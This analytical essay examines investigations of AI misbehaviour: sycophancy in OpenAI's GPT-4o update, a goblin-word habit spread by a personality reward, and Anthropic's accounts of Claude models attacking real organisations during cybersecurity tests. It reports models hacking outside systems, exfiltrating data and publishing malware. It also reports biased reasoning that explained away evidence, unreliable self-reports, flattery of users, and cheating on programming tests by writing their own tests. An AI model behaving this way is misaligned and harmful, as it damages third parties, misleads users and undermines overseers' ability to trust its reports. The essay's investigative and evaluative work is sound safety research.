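With hard training, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 takes the model from flattering occasionally to flattering most of the time, though light training produces no such jump at one third. A team that had tried 0.3 and seen no trouble could reasonably have expected similar results at 0.4.

A change unrelated to user ratings can also move the threshold. Suppose fresher data makes the flattering answers slightly better written, raising their score on the main signal from 0.6 to 0.65. Without any feedback signal, the honest answer still leads by 0.80 to 0.65. With feedback at a weight of 0.3 but without the fresher data, it leads by 0.71 to 0.69. Together, the two changes put the flattering answer ahead by 0.725 to 0.71, and hard training then produces flattery 35% of the time. OpenAI described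 this kind of interaction. In this example, though, a test for sycophancy would have given some warning beforehand, because the feedback signal alone raises the rate of flattery from almost none to 8%.

The formula also implies that training has little flattery to amplify if the model rarely flatters at the start. The example answers used in fine-tuning could therefore matter as much as the rewards.

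### Whether approval favours agreement

OpenAI's explanation also depends on the claim that people tend to reward answers that agree with them. Researchers had evidence for this well before 2025. A 2022 study by Anthropic reported that RLHF did not remove sycophancy and might encourage models to keep it. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed human preferences that Anthropic had collected and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

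In one 2025 study, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In another, they sided with the user in a moral conflict whichever side the user presented. These results show that sycophancy is common, but not that training for approval caused it. Shapira and colleagues describe the evidence up to that point as mostly observational.

Their own experiments are more direct. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Next they used a reward model to pick the best of several replies from an ordinary chatbot. Picking from more replies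 increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the others.

A reward based on human preferences therefore doesn't always favour agreement, and on most of these questions it favoured correction. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that raters who compare two answers will always mistake agreement for quality, and that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. The 30 to 40% figure fits the claim that some bias will remain, but not the idea that collecting better data is pointless. The reward favoured correction on most of the questions, which shows that raters' preferences can also teach honesty.

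A reward model can favour correction on average even when people prefer agreement most of the time. For example, take ten pairs of answers to one question, where the agreeing answer wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs but only 1% in the tenth, because there it is absurd. Reward models are usually trained using log-odds, which are +0.20 for a 55% win and −4.60 for a 1% win. The average over the ten pairs is about −0.28, which favours correction. Whether the thumbs ratings taught flattery therefore depends on how strongly users disliked the worst of it, which OpenAI could have looked up.

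Thumbs ratings may be worse than ordinary preference data. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters partly reward answers that match their own opinions. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. This is a conjecture that they did not test. Their definition of sycophancy is narrow, covering agreement with a false belief but not praise for a café that serves soggy cereal. They cite OpenAI's account as consistent with their theory, so the two should not count as independent evidence about April 2025.

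### How long user approval had been in the training

OpenAI's April statement suggests that users' approval was already a reward in training before that month, because it mentions thumbs ratings as one of the ways the company teaches its models. The May postmortem could give the impression that this began in April. Willison read it that way and was surprised, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for years.

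A later Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a training method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Prelaunch versions that relied heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

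This is consistent with the postmortem, since thumbs ratings could still have been a new signal in April alongside the older comparisons. It also explains more simply why the March version was sycophantic too. If OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences all along, the April update only added more of that training. The weakness of this explanation is that the sources describe how much people liked the model, not how often it flattered them, and people can prefer an answer because it is clearer or friendlier.

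Hill and Valentino-DeVries also support the single-cause explanation. They report that after the rollback, teams examined what had gone into the withdrawn version and found that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. They call this "the culprit", which is much more definite than OpenAI's statement a few days after the rollback that it "may have played a part". They don't say how the teams established the cause, and their information came from OpenAI's employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. Their account may repeat the early diagnosis from the April statement with more confidence seven months later.

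Court cases have added little about the cause so far. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) states that everything in it apart from the defendants' public statements rests "upon information and belief". On sycophancy, the complaint quotes OpenAI's April statement, according to PPC Land, so it repeats the company's explanation and cannot confirm that explanation. PPC Land also calls sycophancy "a designed feature" of GPT-4o, and Tech Justice Law makes a similar charge. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the harm was foreseeable, because staff warned of a risk and the company went ahead. A company can want the popularity that comes with user approval without wanting its chatbot to flatter people.

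### Whether a missing test is a cause

OpenAI's explanation of why it released the update is better supported than its explanation of why the model flattered users, because it concerns the company's own procedures and parts of it are embarrassing. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that it was "slightly off", but OpenAI decided to trust the users. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were already studying related problems.

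Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm most of this and correct one detail. The version that won the A/B test, known inside the company as HH, won partly because its users were more likely to return every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that it praised users too much and tried too hard to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. According to the postmortem, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but never raised it in a formal review. But if the channel existed before the release, as the article's order of events suggests, someone had already identified the problem as sycophancy by then.

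The lack of a sycophancy test may only partly explain why OpenAI released the update. Experienced testers had talked to the model and noticed a problem, but OpenAI overruled them. Willison considered this the biggest mistake of the episode. A new evaluation can reveal a problem nobody has noticed, but it helps less when a company already knows about a problem and gives more weight to other metrics. OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a release addresses this more directly than its promise to measure sycophancy.

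At first, the lack of a sycophancy test does not seem to explain the flattery itself. The weights of HH would have been the same if OpenAI had had ten such tests and ignored them. A good test would probably have stopped the release, but its absence, like the gaps in the airline's test set, does not explain why the fault took the form it did.

OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose among several candidates, which tends to favor flattering models because people like them more. Suppose a company picks the most popular of five models that are equally good in other ways. On average, the winner's popularity will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between popularity and flattery is 0.5, the winner will also be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. This would happen even if none of the training changes had made the models more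 flattering on average.

The release process therefore probably contributed separately from the training. User approval could have influenced the outcome twice, first as a reward in training and then in the choice of HH, when there was no sycophancy score to weigh against it. OpenAI could have checked how much the choice mattered by measuring sycophancy in the rejected candidates. If they were just as sycophantic as HH, the training caused the problem and the choice made no difference.

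The fixes OpenAI listed in May mostly concern detection. They include sycophancy evaluations, a trial phase for volunteers, more weight for expert testers and fuller release notes. None of them changes the reward signals or the way the company combines training changes, although OpenAI blamed both in the same document. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI later adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. They also quote a December 2025 memo in which Altman, under pressure from Google, asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

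## A reward signal traced from outputs: OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI blamed several training changes for the problems with its GPT-4o update, but did not show how any one of them had affected the model's answers. A year later, the company investigated a much less serious fault, and this time it examined the reward scores. ChatGPT had started using goblins in its metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, Hacker News user pants2 quoted lines such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and reported seeing the word in over half of their conversations.

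OpenAI published its explanation on April 29, 2026. One reward signal, meant to teach an optional personality called Nerdy, gave high scores to metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit of using them spread from there. The company reached this conclusion mostly by counting words and comparing scores, without tracing any computation inside the model.

### From a rise to a setting

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases made it unlikely that a few people had just noticed a coincidence, but only the timing linked them to GPT-5.1. A new internet trend or a change in what users asked about could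 have caused the same rise. OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming and didn't investigate further for some months.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked at which conversations contained the goblins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other settings produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio of mentions per response was:

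(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Responses under Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses under other settings. OpenAI argued that an internet trend would have spread more evenly across the settings, which seems right. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games, but they would have to do so implausibly often to explain the whole difference.

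Nerdy users also had a different system prompt, so the concentration of goblin mentions among them did not by itself show that the reward was the cause. The prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Those instructions alone could lead a model to mention goblins, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the quirk. But OpenAI found that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881%, roughly fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the prompt's wording stayed the same, something else must have changed, most likely the training.

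The remaining third of mentions came from other settings. Some were surely ordinary uses of the word "goblin", since people do ask about folklore. Suppose that before GPT-5.1 the word appeared at the same rate for all users. With a third of mentions spread over 97.5% of responses, the rate outside Nerdy would be higher than before only if total use of the word had risen by more than 193%. With GPT-5.1 it had risen by 175%, so a habit confined to Nerdy users could have produced nearly the whole increase. OpenAI describes the increase with GPT-5.4 as even bigger, which probably took it past 193%. Users outside Nerdy were therefore probably seeing more goblins too, and the Nerdy personality could explain that only if its training had affected the model's other answers.

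### Comparing scores on the same task

Because mentions of goblins had increased from one model to the next, OpenAI suspected the training that teaches a model to follow a personality. It used Codex, its programming agent, to go through answers that models had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, the company compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out immediately because it scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

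Comparing answers within one task gives much better evidence than the concentration figure, because it rules out the possibility that goblins were simply common in tasks where every answer scores well, such as writing a funny story. The audit also made the other reward signals less likely causes, because none of them showed so clear a preference.

The strength of the 76.2% result as evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not give. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with a higher score for the creature words in 16 of them. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would have favored the creature words about one time in 75. That would seem convincing if OpenAI had tested only one reward signal, but if it had screened 20 independent signals, at least one would have done this well by luck about a quarter of the time. With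 several hundred datasets, luck could not plausibly explain the result.

The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the preference, which matters too. By the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, a fortyfold rise in a rare word requires an exponent (β times the difference in reward) of about 3.7. With hard training (β = 50), an average difference of 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be enough. A person reading the scored answers could easily overlook a preference that small.

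Researchers had already linked rewards to verbal habits. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward examined words such as "delve", some of which appear three to five times as often in models' writing as in people's, and concluded that training on human preferences was the most likely origin. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a follow-up study on a Llama model linked this training to such words more directly. OpenAI could investigate further because it had the scores from each of its own reward signals.

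### Why goblins

OpenAI's post describes what the reward favoured in two ways that are not equivalent. It first says that the company "unknowingly" gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Later, when describing how the habit spread, it says that the training rewarded a playful style and that some of the rewarded answers happened to contain a verbal tic. In the second account, mentions of goblins accompany high scores without causing them.

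An engineer could test whether the Nerdy reward favours goblins or something else in the answers that mention them, without training anything. The engineer would take a thousand such answers, replace "goblin" with "problem" or "nuisance", and score them again under the same reward. If the reward favours goblins, the scores should fall. If they hardly change, a company that removed only the creatures could expect another tic in their place. OpenAI does not report such a test or say who or what produced the reward scores.

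*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted the day before OpenAI's explanation, collected several outside theories. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had liked goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their influence. After OpenAI published its account, an update to the post declared him right. OpenAI's account supports the exaggeration but doesn't mention raters who liked goblins. In the thread that pants2 started, one commenter suggested that "gremlins in the machine" is an efficient way to describe a messy system, and another suspected a watermark. The concentration in one personality counts against the watermark theory, because a watermark that appeared mainly in 2.5% of responses would be of little use.

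ChatGPT was also using the word "goblin" before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, traces the habit to GPT-4o from old chats and compares it to slang on Tumblr, where people call themselves "art goblins". Tumblr's parent company reportedly agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI train on its data. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, and OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before November. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, because a reward can only reinforce behavior the model already shows, as with flattery in GPT-4o. The Nerdy reward therefore probably amplified the goblins rather than introducing them.

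### How the habit could leave its setting

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only in conversations that had the Nerdy prompt. To check whether the reward also affected other conversations, the company tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This makes an unrelated cause for the mentions without the prompt less likely, and OpenAI concluded that they probably came from the Nerdy training.

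*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a message from the comparison website LM Arena, which confirmed from its own traffic that OpenAI's models had used such words more over time. Arena's visitors presumably could not select ChatGPT's personalities, so they were seeing the habit in models with no personality selected.

A parallel rise, however, does not change the ratio of mentions with the prompt to mentions without it. So if ChatGPT's real traffic resembled the training samples, the ratio of 78 to 1 must have come from the prompt or from an earlier round of training, not from the training that OpenAI tracked. The concentration that led OpenAI to the reward may therefore have been mainly an effect of the prompt, even if the reward caused the growth.

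Some other influence that added goblins everywhere at once would also have produced a parallel rise. The audit of reward signals makes this less likely, but a weak preference in a signal that covers every conversation could have as much influence as a strong preference in a signal that covers a few.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether such a transfer happens, using goblins as one example. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, under one fixed prompt at a time, and then measured how often goblins appeared under that prompt and under others. One of the training prompts was the opening line of the Nerdy personality's instructions. In the experiment below, some models learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, which changed their default behavior, before they learned to do so under a persona.

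| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model was trained only under a persona, its mentions of goblins stayed almost entirely within that persona. But once the model also mentioned goblins in its default manner, more training under the persona raised the rate everywhere else too, from 46.4% to 68.0%. Whether the habit transfers therefore depends on the model's history. This fits OpenAI's account reasonably well, because ChatGPT apparently used the word before the Nerdy reward had taken effect.

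These experiments taught the goblin habit by example, whereas OpenAI used rewards. Zhao and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment, on programming problems where a model could get full marks by writing its own test and passing it. They trained the model only under a prompt that described an expert programmer. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. The rewarded behaviour spread without any preparatory stage. In their other experiments, habits spread further from prompts close to the model's default manner, and an expert programmer is probably closer to that default than a whimsical mentor is.

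OpenAI proposes a second route, through the examples used in fine-tuning. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those contain goblins, so the model writes more of them. The company then uses some of the model's answers as examples in later training. A model trained on these examples mentions goblins more readily, so there are more goblin answers to reward in the next round.

The published shares allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose OpenAI took a representative sample of ChatGPT's answers, including Nerdy ones, and trained a new model on them without their prompts. If the new model copied the frequency of goblins in the sample, it would mention them about 2.9 times as often as the old model did outside Nerdy (97.5 / 33.3), even without any reward. If OpenAI kept each prompt with its answer, the new model might instead learn to associate goblins with Nerdy, as in the second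 row of the table.

OpenAI's evidence for this route came from a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found "many" examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. So the habit did have a way into the next model. But "many" is hard to assess because OpenAI did not give the size of the dataset, and any large body of text will contain some goblins. It would be more useful to compare the share of examples with an inappropriate goblin to the rate in GPT-5.4's ordinary answers. If the share was no higher, copying could have sustained the habit but not increased it.

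### GPT-5.5 and the repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the published shares, the expected fall is at most about 66%, which assumes that former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions as rarely as everyone else. Retiring the setting removed a prompt but did not change the model's weights. The drop therefore confirms that the prompt elicited goblin mentions, but it does not test whether the reward had trained the model to produce them.

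GPT-5.5 is harder to explain because it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy option. This should not have happened if the option itself were the cause. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the root cause. This is plausible, and the creature words in the fine-tuning data support it. But OpenAI does not make clear whether GPT-5.5 was trained with the Nerdy reward, which is possible even though it launched without the personality. If it was, the increase is what OpenAI's explanation predicts, but otherwise the reused answers have to account for all of it.

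For later models, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. In Codex, it told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full, and Gizmodo notes that it appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so any user can run that ablation. It would show how well the instruction suppresses the habit, but not where the habit came from.

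*the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay from May 2026, criticizes the repair as superficial, describing it as "asking the model nicely not to do it". That is a fair description of the repair to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI also changed the training. The essay's criticism about detection is stronger. OpenAI could find this habit because it was a single odd noun, which a text search picks up. A reward could also make a model slightly too sure of itself, or a little quicker to use certain tools, and those habits could spread in the same way without leaving anything to search for. The essay infers that such hidden cases are probably much more common than the ones people notice. It has no count to support this, and experiments by Zhao and colleagues show that some habits stay confined to the setting where a developer taught them. Still, OpenAI saw the goblins in November and did not find the cause until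 spring, even though the word was easy to search for.

A method for stopping a habit from spreading to other prompts would not require developers to notice the habit first. Zhao and colleagues penalised models during training for changes in their behaviour without a system prompt. In one model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. In the programming experiment, the penalty nearly eliminated the cheating and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. It is unknown whether it would work in a model the size of GPT-5.5, whose developer wants much of the default behaviour to change.

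OpenAI does not report testing its explanation directly by training a model without the Nerdy reward and with everything else the same. Its fix allows a weaker test, because a model trained entirely after the change should not have the habit. There seems to be no published follow-up on whether GPT-6 or any other later model still has it. Even if later models don't, some doubt about the cause would remain, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the examples, and the filter alone might have been enough.

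Outsiders can look for the goblins themselves, but a few quick questions won't settle whether a model has the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked five GPT models for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", and a topic in fantasy and adventure, ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins. GPT-5.2 chose the word eight times out of ten in the second test, although OpenAI's counts from real use showed the problem growing after that model. The author took the results as evidence that the goblins were not an effect of training on human feedback, and leaned towards a quirk of programming personas. But a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, and ten attempts at an open question have about a 60% chance of missing a habit that appears in 5% of answers. By the formula used for Claude's 3% drop, a tester would need about 24,000 ordinary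 answers from each model to detect a rise from 4 to 11 answers in 10,000. Arena, which has already drawn the graph once, has that kind of traffic.

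## What the model believed: Anthropic's revised account of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic used a belief to explain why Claude models had attacked real organisations. Nobody can count a belief the way OpenAI counted a word to trace its goblins. The attacks happened in cybersecurity tests that ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. While trying to complete their exercises, the models broke into outside systems, took data and, in one case, published malicious software that real computers installed.

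Each exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic closely examined three incidents, each involving a different model: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The Mythos 5 incident worried the company most.

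### A false belief, then a biased one

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. According to this explanation, the models attacked real systems because the prompt had led them to believe, falsely but arguably reasonably, that those systems were part of the exercise.

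Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a different explanation, attributing the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means reading the evidence selectively to justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic, which had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents, also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

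The July post already contained reasons to doubt that a belief in a simulation explained the incidents. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, so that belief could not explain its actions. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks correctly showed the year as 2026.

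The post also presented it as somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. In September Anthropic replayed the run from that point many times, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. A transcript records only one of the many things a model might have done, and in this case it was an unusual one.

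Both accounts agree that the misconfiguration was a cause. If the tests had been sealed off, no outside organisation would have been harmed. The accounts differ on why the models behaved as they did once they had access. Mackie's point about comparisons is useful here, because the misconfiguration explains why this test did harm and a sealed one would not have, but not why one model attacked where another would have stopped. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always held back, and most of the other models did so more than half the time. The other models were continuing a transcript they had not written, which may have made it easier to stop, but the difference is large.

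A separate incident supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so the misconfiguration that Anthropic blamed in July was not a cause.

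### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it could recognise

In September, Anthropic still relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, despite its known gaps. To check that text against what the model could recognise, the company showed each tool output from the run (the text returned after the model took an action) to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies saw none of the earlier context and were asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read three outputs, or about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

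These percentages come from different measurements, since the copies had to answer a question that nobody asked the model during the run. But unspoken recognition cannot explain most of the gap. Even if Mythos 5 had recognised every output it did not comment on, the total would be 28%, still far below 79%. It is also unclear what the 1.1% is a percentage of, because three cases make 1.1% of about 270 outputs, while the run had nearly 1,900 actions.

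A better reason for caution is that the copies had not seen the prompt, which said there was no internet access. A sensible reader would give that statement some weight. Suppose that after reading the prompt a careful tester puts the odds that the internet is real at 1 to 1,000, and that each new sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Each sign then doubles the odds, so they are about even after ten signs and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real internet after twenty. On these numbers, a tester who had read the prompt could be excused for reaching the wrong conclusion early in the run, but not hundreds of actions later.

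The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but a faithful enough simulation would produce all of them at once. Mythos 5 relied on this possibility when it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". However, the more the supposed simulation has to contain, the less likely it is that anyone built it for an exercise, and by the end of the run it would have had to contain a large part of the internet. Showing the copies each output together with the original prompt would reveal how much of the gap came from the prompt and how much from the model's own earlier reasoning.

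The research model allows a fairer comparison, because it spent about 50,000 tokens openly considering whether its surroundings were real. It read 31% of the evidence as real during that deliberation, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone read 66% as real. The bias is smaller than in Mythos 5 but still considerable, and it recurred when Anthropic replayed the deliberation. The model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

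### Asking the model

Investigators can also stop a transcript at any point, insert a question as if someone had interrupted the test, and collect many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 only about 15% did, and the figure later fell almost to zero. It then jumped to about 40% after the second of two compactions, in which a summary replaces the model's earlier text to save space. The long record of its own reasoning may have made the model less likely to acknowledge possible real effects, although the first compaction produced no such jump.

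The wording of a question also affects the answer. When the question came as a private note that the test's operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. When told that it had explained away evidence that the situation was real, the research model always admitted at least some bias.

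These confessions are weak evidence because the questions are leading and chatbots tend to agree with the person asking. As with Grok's changing accounts of its July 2025 posts, an investigator needs another way to check the answers.

Mythos 5 resisted more than the others, and its resistance may be more informative. In the cases where it had admitted some chance of doing harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. It had received no new evidence, so the two answers cannot both be honest estimates.

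Even the 5% would not have justified going ahead. Let p be the chance that the target is real, H the harm if it is, and G the value of completing the exercise if it isn't. Carrying on makes sense only if

(1 − p) × G > p × H, which means p < G / (G + H)

If the harm is 100 times as bad as success is good, the highest acceptable chance of harm is about 1%. At 5%, the expected harm is more than five times the expected gain. The charge of recklessness therefore holds even if Mythos 5 meant what it wrote, so it is easier to support than the charge of biased reasoning.

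### Editing the transcript

Resampling tests what the model does, so it doesn't rely on the model's self-reports. The investigator takes the transcript up to a chosen action, changes something in it and lets the model continue many times. Another Claude model simulates the outside systems, so the replays don't affect real ones, and a third counts how often the harmful action recurs. This method applies the isolated change, one of the six kinds of evidence listed earlier, to a belief. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it.

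Anthropic edited the run at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan.

| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, at action 67 | Remarks that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% continued with the original plan; 22% looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
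| A reminder of what was in scope, as the last thing the model read | 90% stopped |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| No reminder | None stopped |

The first row is the main evidence against the July account. If both figures come from the same replays, then in at least 33% of them (88 + 45 − 100) the model remarked that the target might be real and went ahead anyway. Because it said only that the target might be real, these replays do not show the model attacking a target it was sure was real. In the second row, where the situation was unambiguous, it gave up its original plan.

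The hints may instead have failed simply because the prompt still contained the false statement that there was no internet access, and the model kept relying on it. In July, Anthropic itself thought Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had told it that it did have access. A replay with the false statement corrected would test this explanation, but the September account does not report one.

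Anthropic suspects that the scope reminder weakened because of a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity override the instruction. Intermediate distances gave rates of 55% and 45%. All four rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 replays at each distance. If there were 20, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 90% and 40% about one time in 450, but the decline from 55% to 40% could easily be noise. It is also unclear whether the model's activity weakened the reminder or any three turns would have. Filling those turns with unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations.

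In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK institute ran similar experiments on the institute's incident. They took the summary that the model would have carried forward and added statements indicating that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 stated more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

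That last rate is higher than Anthropic's 0%, but three cases out of 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The institute also put its instruction in a summary of earlier work, whereas Anthropic put its outright statement in the output the model had just received. Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests that an instruction would have less effect in the summary.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models. How inconsistent a model seems therefore depends partly on the question asked.

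### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns these numbers into a descriptive paragraph. Another, the template lens, measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a given word.

Where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the template lens found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder described the environment as real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive, which seems right. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the 44 cases mean little unless we know how often it produces the same description when the environment really is simulated.

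The autoencoder also described 103 of the model's 2,430 follow-up answers as rationalisations, using phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. The research model's 210 answers produced 10 such signals. For comparison, Anthropic checked the answers in which that model accepted that its target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. But the published figures suggest there were only 15 of these answers, and at the same rate of about 5%, 15 answers would produce no signals about half the time.

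Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. But both depend on the model's account of itself, which misled the company in July. The edited transcripts deserve more weight on this question because they compare the model's actions under different conditions, and Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons of that kind.

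### What "believed" can mean

A person who believes a gun is unloaded will usually say so, judge it unloaded when shown it, and handle it accordingly. Mythos 5's statements, judgments and actions were not consistent in this way. It wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but judged most of the evidence to be real when it saw each piece alone. It acted much the same whether its surroundings were simulated or real, until somebody told it outright which they were. Its statements, its judgments or its actions could each count as what it "believed", and Anthropic reports that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions.

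*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating alarming behaviour, suggests that the word "believed" may not fit at all. In a passage credited mostly to Jack Lindsey, it raises the possibility that models are "split-brained". A model may hold a belief while processing one word but not the next, or one part of the network may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. For practical purposes, the essay calls something a motivation if it is a simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour across many situations.

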